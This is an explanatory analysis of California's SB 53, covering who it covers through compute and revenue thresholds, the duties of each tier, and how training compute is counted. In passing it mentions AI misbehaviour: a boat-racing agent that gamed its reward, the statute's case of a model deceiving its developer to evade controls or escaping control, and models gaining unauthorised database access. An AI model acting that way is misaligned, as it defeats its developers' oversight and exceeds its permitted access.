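# Who California's SB 53 covers: the compute and revenue thresholds for frontier AI developers

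## What SB 53 requires and why its definitions matter

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is a safety law for the AI models that take the most computation to build. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Companies at the leading edge, or "frontier", of AI must now publish information about their models, report certain accidents to the state and leave their safety staff free to report dangers. The act does not require models to be licensed or to meet a set level of safety before release.

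SB 53 targets catastrophic risk. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text as reproduced in the archive AGORA, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or an act amounting to murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. A model whose bad advice wipes $2 billion off a company's share price would not meet the definition, because bad advice of this kind is not one of the listed behaviours and the act does not treat lost equity value as property damage.

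SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt, after Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom also asked a group of academics how the state should proceed, and they responded in June 2025 with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called its approach "trust but verify". SB 53 adopted much of the report's advice and passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

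*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, explains SB 53's approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. The law lets the companies, which hold most of the technical knowledge, design their own precautions, but requires them to disclose enough for others to check. The study lists which companies the rules should cover among the early choices that will shape California's practice for years. Scott Singer, its lead writer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 California report, so this is not quite an outsider's view, but coverage matters regardless because a disclosure law produces information only about the companies it covers.

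In its findings, the legislature discusses tracking the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also concedes that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. No official designates the covered companies, so each company has to determine for itself whether it meets the definitions.

### The technical vocabulary

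A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how an input becomes an output. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs are good. A foundation model, such as the ones behind chatbots, is trained on broad data, can produce many kinds of output, and can be adapted to many tasks. For contrast, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025) describes Netflix's recommendation system, which learns from viewing habits and only recommends programmes.

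Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, used in training. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and counts operations on both whole numbers (integers) and numbers with a fractional part (floating-point numbers). The threshold is a total, not a speed. The two are easy to confuse, and the committee's own description of SB 1047 expands the abbreviation FLOP as floating-point operations "per second". A cluster of chips that performs 10^20 operations a second reaches 10^26 in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A cluster a tenth as fast reaches the same total in just under four months.

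Training often continues after the first long run, through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the compute used for both can count towards the 10^26 threshold. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour, for instance training it on legal documents to make it better at legal work. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This can produce behaviour the developer didn't intend. The committee retells the story of a system that Dario Amodei, later head of the AI company Anthropic, trained to score points in a boat-racing video game. The system ignored the race and circled a harbour, crashing and catching fire, because the power-ups there were worth more points.

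### From foundation model to large frontier developer

Section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code contains the definitions. Four of them decide who the act covers, and each builds on the one before:

```
foundation model         = AI model
                           and trained on a broad data set
                           and designed for generality of output
                           and adaptable to a wide range of tasks

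frontier model           = foundation model
                           and training compute > 10^26 operations

frontier developer       = person who has trained, or begun to
                           train, a frontier model

large frontier developer = frontier developer
                           and gross revenue, with affiliates,
                           > $500 million in the preceding
                           calendar year
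```

("Person" here includes companies, and affiliates are companies under common control with the developer.)

The definitions nest, so failing one condition rules out every definition that depends on it. A laboratory that uses 10^27 operations to train a model that can only forecast the weather exceeds the compute threshold tenfold, but the model is not a foundation model, so training it does not make the laboratory a frontier developer. A retailer with $200 billion in sales that has only trained small models is not a frontier developer either, because revenue alone does not qualify a company. A start-up with no revenue that trains a general-purpose model on 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, in the lower tier.

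In everyday use, "frontier model" has a looser meaning than it does in the act, which causes confusion. The committee listed DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, among its examples of modern frontier models. A month later, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) wrote in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that DeepSeek's latest models would not meet the act's threshold. Both statements can be true because the committee was describing capability, while the act defines the term by the amount of compute used in training.

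The 10^26 threshold determines which models the act covers, as well as which companies. The act defines catastrophic risk, reportable incidents and "deploy" (roughly, making a model available to outsiders) in terms of frontier models. A developer with one model above the threshold and another below it therefore owes a transparency report only for the one above. If something goes badly wrong with the model below it, the act encourages but does not require a report to the state.

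### What each tier must do

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (written protocols for managing catastrophic risk) | None | Publish one and follow it; review it yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Transparency report, by the time of deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Website, means of contact, release date, languages, output types, intended uses, restrictions | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, other steps under the framework |
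| Internal use of frontier models | None | Summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessment to the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the same office within 15 days of discovery; alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nothing further |
| Truthfulness | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management | None about compliance with the framework either |
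| Whistleblowers | No gagging clauses or retaliation; clear notice of rights | An anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person reporting |

The columns differ greatly in how much they require of a company. A company can fill in the basic transparency report from its own product page, and may include it in the model card or system card (the technical description that developers commonly publish with a model). The framework takes more work because it has to describe how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles models that only its own staff use. The company chooses the framework's content but must then comply with it.

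SB 53 does not require an outside auditor to check any of this. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that these laws regulate who may conduct audits but do not require developers to have one.

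Incident reporting covers both tiers, but the threshold is high. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm: death or bodily injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, death or bodily injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. Such an intrusion would not obviously be reportable if nobody was hurt, the losses were modest and the model had not deceived its developer. Developers and members of the public can submit reports through a confidential portal, linked from the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*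 page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

Several good summaries of the act misstate which duties apply only to large frontier developers. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe incident reporting as a duty of large frontier developers only, but section 22757.13 requires it of every frontier developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that all frontier developers must summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments in the transparency report, but only large ones must. The mistake about incidents is more dangerous for a company below $500 million in revenue, which could wrongly conclude that it need not report them.

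### Only large frontier developers face the civil penalty

Section 22757.15 lets the Attorney General sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It covers missing or deficient documents, false statements, unreported incidents and a developer's failure to follow its own framework. But the section applies to "a large frontier developer", and nothing else in the chapter sets a fine for the lower tier. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue would therefore break the law by releasing a model without a transparency report, but would face no fine under the chapter.

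This looks deliberate, or at least consistent with the legislature's wish to spare smaller companies. The committee describes the penalty in the same terms but does not say why the other frontier developers are exempt from it. Some other California statute might still apply to them, since section 5 of the act preserves existing rights and remedies, but that would have to be argued in court.

Even for the upper tier, the penalties are modest. The $1 million maximum is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and far less for the biggest companies. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

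### Whistleblower protection reaches smaller models

The whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code, where Section 1107 has its own definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. These closely track the definitions in the Business and Professions Code, except that they use "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". The employer still has to be a frontier developer, but the employee's concern can be about a foundation model that is not a frontier model.

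Suppose a company has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and another with 5 × 10^25. An engineer assessing the smaller model finds that it gives expert-level help with making a pathogen, and so has reasonable cause to believe that it poses a catastrophic risk and that the danger to the public is specific and substantial. The company does not have to publish a transparency report for that model, but it may not punish the engineer for reporting the danger to the Attorney General. If the company had trained only the smaller model, it would not be a frontier developer, and this chapter would not protect the engineer.

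*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) describes the Labor Code protection as covering risks "posed by frontier models", which is narrower than the statute's text. It is hard to tell whether the legislature meant the wider version. The two-tier scheme was added by amendment in early September 2025, about a week before the final votes, and the same round of amendments removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill's other duties. The Labor Code wording could be left over from an earlier draft, but the chapter's title refers to "Catastrophic Risks in AI Foundation Models", which suggests the wording was intentional. A court would start from the words as enacted, and section 5 requires it to construe the act liberally.

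The whistleblower chapter also gives the act some force against developers in the lower tier. Covered employees may report violations of the transparency rules as well as dangers, so an employee who reveals a missing transparency report is protected even though the company faces no fine for the omission. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue any frontier developer, large or not, and recover attorney's fees if they win. Once an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to the employer's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing otherwise.

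The chapter protects only a small group of people. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed contractors, and the committee notes that this leaves outside auditors and red-teamers (people hired to attack a model to find its weaknesses) unprotected. Other employees must rely on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

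## How training compute is counted against the 10^26 threshold

Nearly every duty in SB 53 depends on whether someone has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but the act barely explains how to count them. The rule is two sentences in subdivision (i) of section 22757.11, one setting the number and the other adding later rounds of training to the total. It includes no formula or margin of error, and no agency has express power to issue counting rules. Transparency reports do not have to include training compute, so a developer can conclude that its model falls below the threshold without publishing its compute figure.

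### The number and where it came from

AGORA's copy of the act defines a frontier model as one trained using "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The act has no buffer around this threshold. A developer has to publish a transparency report for a model if its best estimate of the training compute is 1.01 × 10^26 operations, but not if it is 9.9 × 10^25, even if both estimates could easily be off by a fifth.

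"Integer or floating-point" refers to number formats. Chips can store numbers with more or fewer bits, and halving the bits typically doubles the operations a chip can perform each second, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Union's Joint Research Centre. The statute doesn't weight operations by format, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers counts the same as multiplying two 32-bit numbers, and a developer can't get below the threshold by switching to a format with fewer bits. This seems sensible, because the study reports that for the same number of operations, a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit.

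Compute is harder to count for models with one-bit weights, which replace most multiplications with simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that these models' compute could be as little as a fortieth of what the usual formula gives. They get that figure by comparing energy use, but SB 53 counts operations, and an addition is still an operation however little electricity it takes. The discount therefore looks too generous for California. The study's more general advice, to count the operations that the chips actually perform, fits the statute better.

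The 10^26 figure and the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" both come from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order required companies to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than that amount of compute. The department could change the technical conditions, and Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) warned that the order could come to cover more models as a result. California's number is written into the statute, so changing it takes another act of the legislature.

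President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), but others had already copied the 10^26 figure. The federal AI Diffusion Framework used it to identify "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*), while the EU's AI Act set its own threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. Senator Wiener had already borrowed the federal wording for SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. That wording appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* and in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's later *SB 1047*. By the time of the Assembly document, the bill also had a cost test and a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model it already covered. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning and instead adds the compute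 used for it to a running total.

### Later training adds to the total

The total must include the compute used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ..." that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A model that starts below the threshold can therefore become a frontier model through later updates.

Suppose a company trains a base model with 8.0 × 10^25 operations, uses another 1.2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and releases the result as version 1, for a total of 9.2 × 10^25. Six months later it trains version 1 further with 1.0 × 10^25 operations and releases the result as version 2, bringing the total to 1.02 × 10^26. Version 2 is a frontier model even though no single round of training reached the threshold. Version 1 stays below the threshold because the later operations count only toward version 2.

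Compute does not add up across separate branches in this way. If the company makes a coding model and a legal model from version 1, spending 0.5 × 10^25 operations on each, both models have a total of 9.7 × 10^25. The company has used 1.02 × 10^26 operations on the whole family, but no single model's total exceeds 10^26.

Later modifications count only if "the developer applies" them, so a customer who fine-tunes version 1 does not push the original company over the threshold. Whether the original company's 9.2 × 10^25 operations count toward the customer's total is a harder question, which belongs with the definition of a frontier developer.

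The effect of "material" is less clear. On the most natural reading, it limits only the "other" modifications, so all fine-tuning counts, however slight. This rarely affects the total much, because fine-tuning on example answers takes little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that it took about 1 per cent as much compute as the original training for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. But reinforcement learning took about a fifth of the compute budget for DeepSeek's R1. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written in 2025 with policy staff from Google DeepMind, compute for this kind of training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training, the long first run on broad data, was growing four- or fivefold a year. Nobody can sustain tenfold growth every few months for long, but even a brief period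 of it makes the rules for counting reinforcement learning much more important than they were when Biden signed his order.

### Estimating compute from parameters and tokens

The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, have both published guidance on measuring training compute. The Commission's is in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), and the Forum's is in its *Issue Brief*. Neither document is binding under SB 53, though a developer defending its count would probably cite one of them. Both accept two methods of estimation.

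The first uses the size of the model and the amount of data. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it makes a forward pass, in which it multiplies its parameters by the incoming numbers and adds up the results to make a prediction. This takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. A backward pass then works out how to adjust each parameter so that the prediction improves, and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for every token:

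```
training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
```

For a model with 500 billion active parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9.0 × 10^25 operations.

The formula specifies "active" parameters because of sparse models, mainly mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks and send each token through only a few of them. The others perform no arithmetic on that token, so they add nothing to the count. If the model with 500 billion active parameters had 2 trillion in total, using the total in the formula would give 3.6 × 10^26, which is four times too high and well over the threshold. Readers of the EU guidance could make this mistake because the European Commission writes the formula with total parameters, but it offers that version only for some dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token.

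The formula leaves out some of the computation a model does to relate the tokens of a long text to one another. The omission makes little difference for Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6 per cent. They recommend a more detailed formula if a developer trains mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. Even a 6 per cent difference could put a model over the threshold if the formula gives 9.6 × 10^25.

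### Estimating compute from chips and time

The other method starts from the hardware:

```
training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time
```

Peak speed is the most operations a chip could perform each second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chip achieves in practice. It is typically 20 to 60 per cent for language models, because chips spend time moving data through memory and waiting for earlier steps to finish.

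The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations a second (989 teraFLOP/s) for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 3.96 × 10^19 operations a second and reaches 10^26 in about 29 days. At 60 per cent it would take about 20 days, and at 20 per cent about 59. The 29-day run uses roughly 70 million chip-hours, which helps explain why a supporter's statement in the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 describes companies at this scale as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

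The peak speed has to match the number format used in training. A developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic but enters the 16-bit peak will report about half the true figure. Hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips, but Erben and colleagues think averages for the whole run are good enough. They cite an estimate that frequent failures cut utilisation by only about 1 per cent when Meta trained Llama 3.

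For 23 models with enough published information to try both methods, Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference is small when regulators are sorting models by powers of ten, but large near a fixed threshold. One method might put a model at 8.0 × 10^25 and the other at 1.12 × 10^26, and SB 53 does not establish which of them prevails.

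Experts also disagree about which method is better. The Frontier Model Forum considers the parameter formula more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulators, because it is simple and doesn't require companies to reveal their designs. They also recommend that developers report both figures and take the geometric mean, which here is about 9.5 × 10^25. (An annex to the same study uses the harmonic mean instead, which gives 9.3 × 10^25.) For SB 53, the parameter formula seems the better guide in a close case, because it can separate the kinds of computing that subdivision (i) lists, while hardware records show only how heavily the chips were used.

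### A model that falls on either side of the line

Suppose the developer of the 9.0 × 10^25 model improves it with reinforcement learning. The model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts at problems. Generating each token requires only a forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter. The developer then selects 1.67 trillion of those tokens and trains the model on them, which takes six operations per parameter for each token.

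```
original run          6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.0 × 10^13)   = 9.0 × 10^25
generating attempts   2 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.0 × 10^13)   = 1.0 × 10^25
training on attempts  6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.67 × 10^12)  = 0.5 × 10^25

total with generation                                   = 1.05 × 10^26
total without generation                                = 9.5 × 10^25
```

This is a frontier model if all the compute used for generation counts, but it falls 5 per cent below the threshold if none does. A developer might also count generation only for the tokens it kept, which adds about 0.17 × 10^25 operations and brings the total to 9.7 × 10^25, still below the threshold.

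The text gives some support to the lower figure. It defines a frontier model as one "trained using" the stated amount of computing power, and an engineer could reasonably say that a model trains only while its weights are changing. The European Commission uses this narrower measure for ordinary general-purpose models and the wider one to decide whether a model belongs in the EU's most heavily regulated class.

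But the larger figure is better supported. Subdivision (i) requires developers to include computing "for" reinforcement learning, and producing attempts is part of that process, since without them there would be nothing to score. Section 5's instruction to construe the act liberally also supports the larger figure. A court could still reject this reading, and a developer at 9.5 × 10^25 would have reason to resist it.

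Generation will not always be such a small part of the total. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The system used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move, because it searched through many possible continuations, and about 10^11 to train on that move. A count that left out generation would have missed more than 99 per cent of the operations. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, so it would not have been a foundation model at any size, but language models increasingly learn from their own attempts in a similar way.

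### How the Commission and the Forum would treat the disputed items

The Commission is interpreting the EU's AI Act, and a recital in the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The Forum was instead proposing principles for any law that might use a compute threshold, and its list of activities to count is shorter.

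| Item | SB 53, subdivision (i) | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts generated for reinforcement learning | Probably included | Included if not public, discarded attempts too | No rule |
| Synthetic data for the original run | Unclear | Included unless the data are public | No rule |
| Failed experiments and abandoned versions | Probably excluded | Exploratory work excluded | Excluded |
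| Training the larger model in distillation | Probably excluded | Excluded | No rule |
| Merged models | Unclear | Compute behind all the merged weights included | All included if the parts then train together |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Unclear | Excluded | Excluded |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Same weight as any other | Same weight | Same weight |
| Tolerance | None | 30 per cent | Approximations below 5 per cent in total |

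Under the Commission's rules, the worked example totals 1.05 × 10^26 operations. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, since the developer could not have found the ten without the rest. The Forum's brief does not settle whether to count the discarded samples. Its rule against counting discarded material concerns versions of a model and does not readily extend to discarded text.

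The tolerances can also decide whether California's law covers a model. The Commission accepts an estimate if the true figure is within 30 per cent of it, so a developer whose model really used 1.05 × 10^26 operations could report as little as 8.1 × 10^25. That margin would take the model out of California's law, though the model would still be far above the EU threshold of 10^25. Even the Forum's allowance would be enough, because cutting 4.8 per cent from 1.05 × 10^26 leaves slightly less than 10^26. Erben and colleagues would go further and let developers skip detailed tracking of items that together make up less than a fifth of the total, which would cover all the reinforcement learning in the example. California's Attorney General may not accept any of these tolerances.

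Repeated calculations could have a larger effect than reinforcement learning. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them again when needed. Doing this for every intermediate result would require about one extra forward pass per token, adding 3.0 × 10^25 operations to the example's original run and bringing that run alone to 1.2 × 10^26. The Commission and the Forum both reasonably exclude these operations because they save memory without improving the model, and the usual formula also leaves them out. But the chips perform them during training, and subdivision (i) has no exception for them. Anyone using the hardware method has to check whether the utilisation figure includes them.

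### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are texts or other examples that a model has produced for use in training. When a developer makes them before the original run, the computing power used does not clearly fall under any of the categories in subdivision (i), because it is neither part of that run nor "subsequent" to it. But a list introduced by "shall include" is not necessarily complete, so a court could decide that the developer used this computing power to train the model.

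Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data took about 25 per cent of the pre-training compute budget for phi-4, a small language model, but calls this a relatively extreme case. If the developer of the 9.0 × 10^25 model spent even half that share, counting the extra 1.1 × 10^25 or so would put the model over the threshold before counting any reinforcement learning.

Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer could reuse to train other models, but would count it when the data depend on the current state of the model in training, as in a reinforcement learning loop. They reason that generating reusable data does not directly update the model's parameters, and that the data are just as valuable for training other models. They also want to avoid an artificial distinction between companies that generate their own data and companies that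 get the same data from outside, since both could end up with the same model. A company that buys data might be unable to count the compute anyway, because the supplier's chips and the size of its model may be secret. They acknowledge that this recommendation is hard to reconcile with the EU recital. SB 53 has no such recital, so the case for excluding reusable data is stronger under California law than under EU law.

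Under the Commission's exception for public data, a developer that publishes its synthetic data doesn't have to count the compute used to generate it, because nobody can reliably tell that data from other public text. A company that adopted the Commission's approach in California could therefore reduce its official compute total by putting a dataset online, without changing the model.

### Distillation and reward models

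In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student gets much of the benefit of the teacher's training with a fraction of the compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities while using about 3 per cent of the compute.

For example, a teacher model with 1 trillion active parameters might use 2 × 10^26 operations in training, and its student might have 100 billion active parameters and train on 20 trillion tokens.

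- Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations.
- Running the teacher over the same tokens, so that the student can imitate it, takes 4.0 × 10^25.
- Training the teacher in the first place took 2 × 10^26.

The student model's total is 5.2 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, but it rises to 2.5 × 10^26 if the teacher's training counts. The Commission expressly excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues also exclude it, but they would count the compute used to run the teacher. SB 53 probably excludes the teacher's training too, because the cumulative rule covers modifications to "a preceding foundation model" and distillation produces a new set of weights without modifying the teacher.

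A company that trained both models would still be a frontier developer because of the teacher. But it would not have to publish a transparency report for the student, which may well be the model most of its customers use.

The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models, the separate models that score attempts in reinforcement learning, but it has no specific rule for the compute used to run them. If a reward model as large as the main model processes all 10 trillion tokens in the worked example, that adds another 1.0 × 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues would count this compute, and the phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning is arguably wide enough to cover it. Counting both generation and scoring brings the example's total to 1.15 × 10^26.

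### Failed runs and merged models

The Forum and the Commission agree more about experiments. Developers often train small models to test an idea, or start a large run and abandon it. The Forum excludes abandoned versions because their training does not carry over to the final model. The Commission excludes experiments that contribute only by informing the researchers. Subdivision (i) is consistent with these exclusions because it refers to "the original training run" in the singular. On this reading, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would not be a frontier model, even if its developer used another 3 × 10^26 on dozens of experiments.

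If a training run crashes halfway and the developer resumes from saved weights, the compute used before the save still counts, because the final model builds on it. If the developer restarts from scratch, the first half becomes a discarded version.

Merging combines separate branches into one model, in the simplest case by averaging the weights of two models. The coding and legal models described earlier each used 9.7 × 10^25 operations, including 9.2 × 10^25 from the original run they share. Erben and colleagues would count the shared run once and then add the compute unique to each branch, giving 1.02 × 10^26. The merged model would be over the threshold, although the two models were each under it and merging them took almost no compute. Adding their full totals would give 1.94 × 10^26, but that counts the original run twice.

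If a developer combines several models and then trains the combination, the Forum treats the result as one model with all the compute of its parts. A chatbot and a safety filter that merely run side by side remain two models. Erben and colleagues are less consistent. They add up the unique compute for averaged models, but when a developer starts a mixture of experts from existing models, they would count only the largest one, for practicality. Ten models of 2 × 10^25 each would then count as 2 × 10^25 instead of 2 × 10^26. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way, though they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so. The lower figure is hard to defend under SB 53, because the developer used all ten runs to train the weights in the finished model.

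Outsiders face the same uncertainties but know much less about how a company trained its model. Epoch AI, whose public estimates are among the few available, counts the compute used for pre-training and post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow it) but leaves out other uses, such as synthetic data generation. If Epoch estimates that a model is slightly under 10^26, the developer's own total under SB 53 could still be above the threshold.

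## When a company becomes a frontier developer

A company can become a frontier developer before it has released a model, or even finished training one. Subdivision (h) of section 22757.11 sets two conditions, and neither mentions release:

```
1. The person has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model.
2. For that model, the person has used, or intends to use, enough
   computing power to meet the specifications in subdivision (i).
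```

The definition covers finished models through the words "has trained" and "has used", and training runs still in progress through "initiated" and "intends". Coverage can therefore depend on the computing power a company plans to use as well as what it has already used.

### Coverage can begin on the first day of a run

Suppose a company plans a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations and starts it on 1 March, at a steady 2 × 10^24 operations a day. The company becomes a frontier developer on 1 March, even though the total doesn't pass 10^26 until around 20 April, the run ends in mid-May, and the company releases the model in September.

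Subdivision (i) defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, but no such model exists on 1 March. Under a strict reading, nobody could initiate the training of a frontier model, only complete it, and the word "initiated" would have no effect. A court would probably avoid that result by treating the planned model as a frontier model from the start.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or plans to train, a frontier model and has access to the necessary compute. Under the enacted definition, however, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training the model, even if it has not yet secured all the chips, provided it intends to finish. Reserving the chips and announcing the model is not enough if training has not begun.

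The duties then take effect at different times. In the example, the whistleblower rules apply from 1 March, so the company must tell its safety staff about their rights while the model is still training. If its revenue puts it in the upper tier, it also needs a published framework by that date, because AGORA's copy of the act has no grace period. The transparency report is not due until September, because only deployment triggers it. Letting outside testers try the model in August would not count as deployment, because the act excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model. A company that only uses its model internally never has to publish a transparency report for it, but is still a frontier developer.

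It is less clear whether the company must report incidents during the run. By 1 April it has used about 6.2 × 10^25 operations. If someone stole the weights that day and a death resulted, the company would have to report the incident only if the partly trained model counted as a "frontier model". Subdivision (h) uses that term for a model whose training has only begun, so reporting is safer.

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider (roughly, a developer that puts a model on the market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold for the most heavily regulated class of models, or of knowing that it will, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. SB 53 doesn't require such notice, so California may not learn that a training run has created a new frontier developer until the model comes out.

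Once a company has finished training a frontier model, there is no obvious point at which it stops being a frontier developer. A company that finished training one in 2025 "has trained" a frontier model, so the act covered it from 1 January 2026. Deleting or selling the model would not change that.

### Abandoned runs and runs that stop short

Suppose instead that the company abandons the training run on 1 April. It initiated the run, but it has not used 10^26 operations on the model and no longer intends to. On the most natural reading, it stops being a frontier developer when it abandons the run. If it only pauses the run and intends to resume, it remains one.

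Dropping the plan does not erase earlier violations, but it could complicate a whistleblower's case. If an engineer reported a danger in March and lost her job in June, her employer might argue that it was no longer a frontier developer when it dismissed her. She could reply that the act applied when she made the report. The act's wording does not settle the question, though a court construing the act liberally might well agree with her.

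A company that plans to stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, and does stop there, never becomes a frontier developer. The act does not prohibit designing a run to avoid coverage. But the planned total must include later stages. A company that intends to use 9.5 × 10^25 operations for the original run and another 1.0 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning is a frontier developer from the first day of the original run.

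If a company sets out to use 9.5 × 10^25 operations, likes the early results and extends the run to 1.3 × 10^26, it becomes a frontier developer when it decides to extend, which may be weeks before the total reaches 10^26. If it overshoots by accident, it becomes one when the total passes 10^26. A company might also plan to stop at 8 × 10^25 unless the model is doing well, and in that case to continue to 2 × 10^26. The act doesn't specify whether that counts as intending to use 2 × 10^26.

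The Attorney General, or an employee suing over retaliation, would have to prove intention. Budgets, chip reservations and staff messages would be evidence. The settings of the run would be too, because developers usually decide in advance how many tokens a run will process and schedule the size of the weight adjustments to match.

### Fine-tuning another company's model

So far one company has done all the training. The definition becomes much harder to apply when a second company builds on the first one's work. Suppose a startup downloads an open-weight model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and fine-tunes it into a better general assistant:

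```
original run, by the other company    2.00 × 10^26
fine-tuning, by the startup           0.05 × 10^26
total behind the finished model       2.05 × 10^26
```

The startup has contributed about 2.4 per cent of the total operations, or a twentieth of the 10^26 threshold. It is a frontier developer only if operations performed by others also count towards its total.

On a cumulative reading, all of them do. The count in subdivision (i) includes "the original training run" and whatever the developer later does to "a preceding foundation model", and neither phrase is limited to the developer's own earlier work. The startup's model is therefore a frontier model. Subdivision (h) refers back to the specifications in (i), which arguably brings in the same counting rule. This reading is weakest on the verb, because to make the startup a frontier developer, a court would have to find that it "has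 used" computing power that a different company used, perhaps years earlier.

If (h) counts only the compute a developer has used itself, the startup is not a frontier developer, because (h) refers to what "the person" has used and the startup has used 5 × 10^24 operations. The finished model may still be a frontier model under (i). This reading has some support in the statute's structure, since the legislature had little reason to add a separate condition about the person's own use if it wanted to include everyone who fine-tunes a frontier model.

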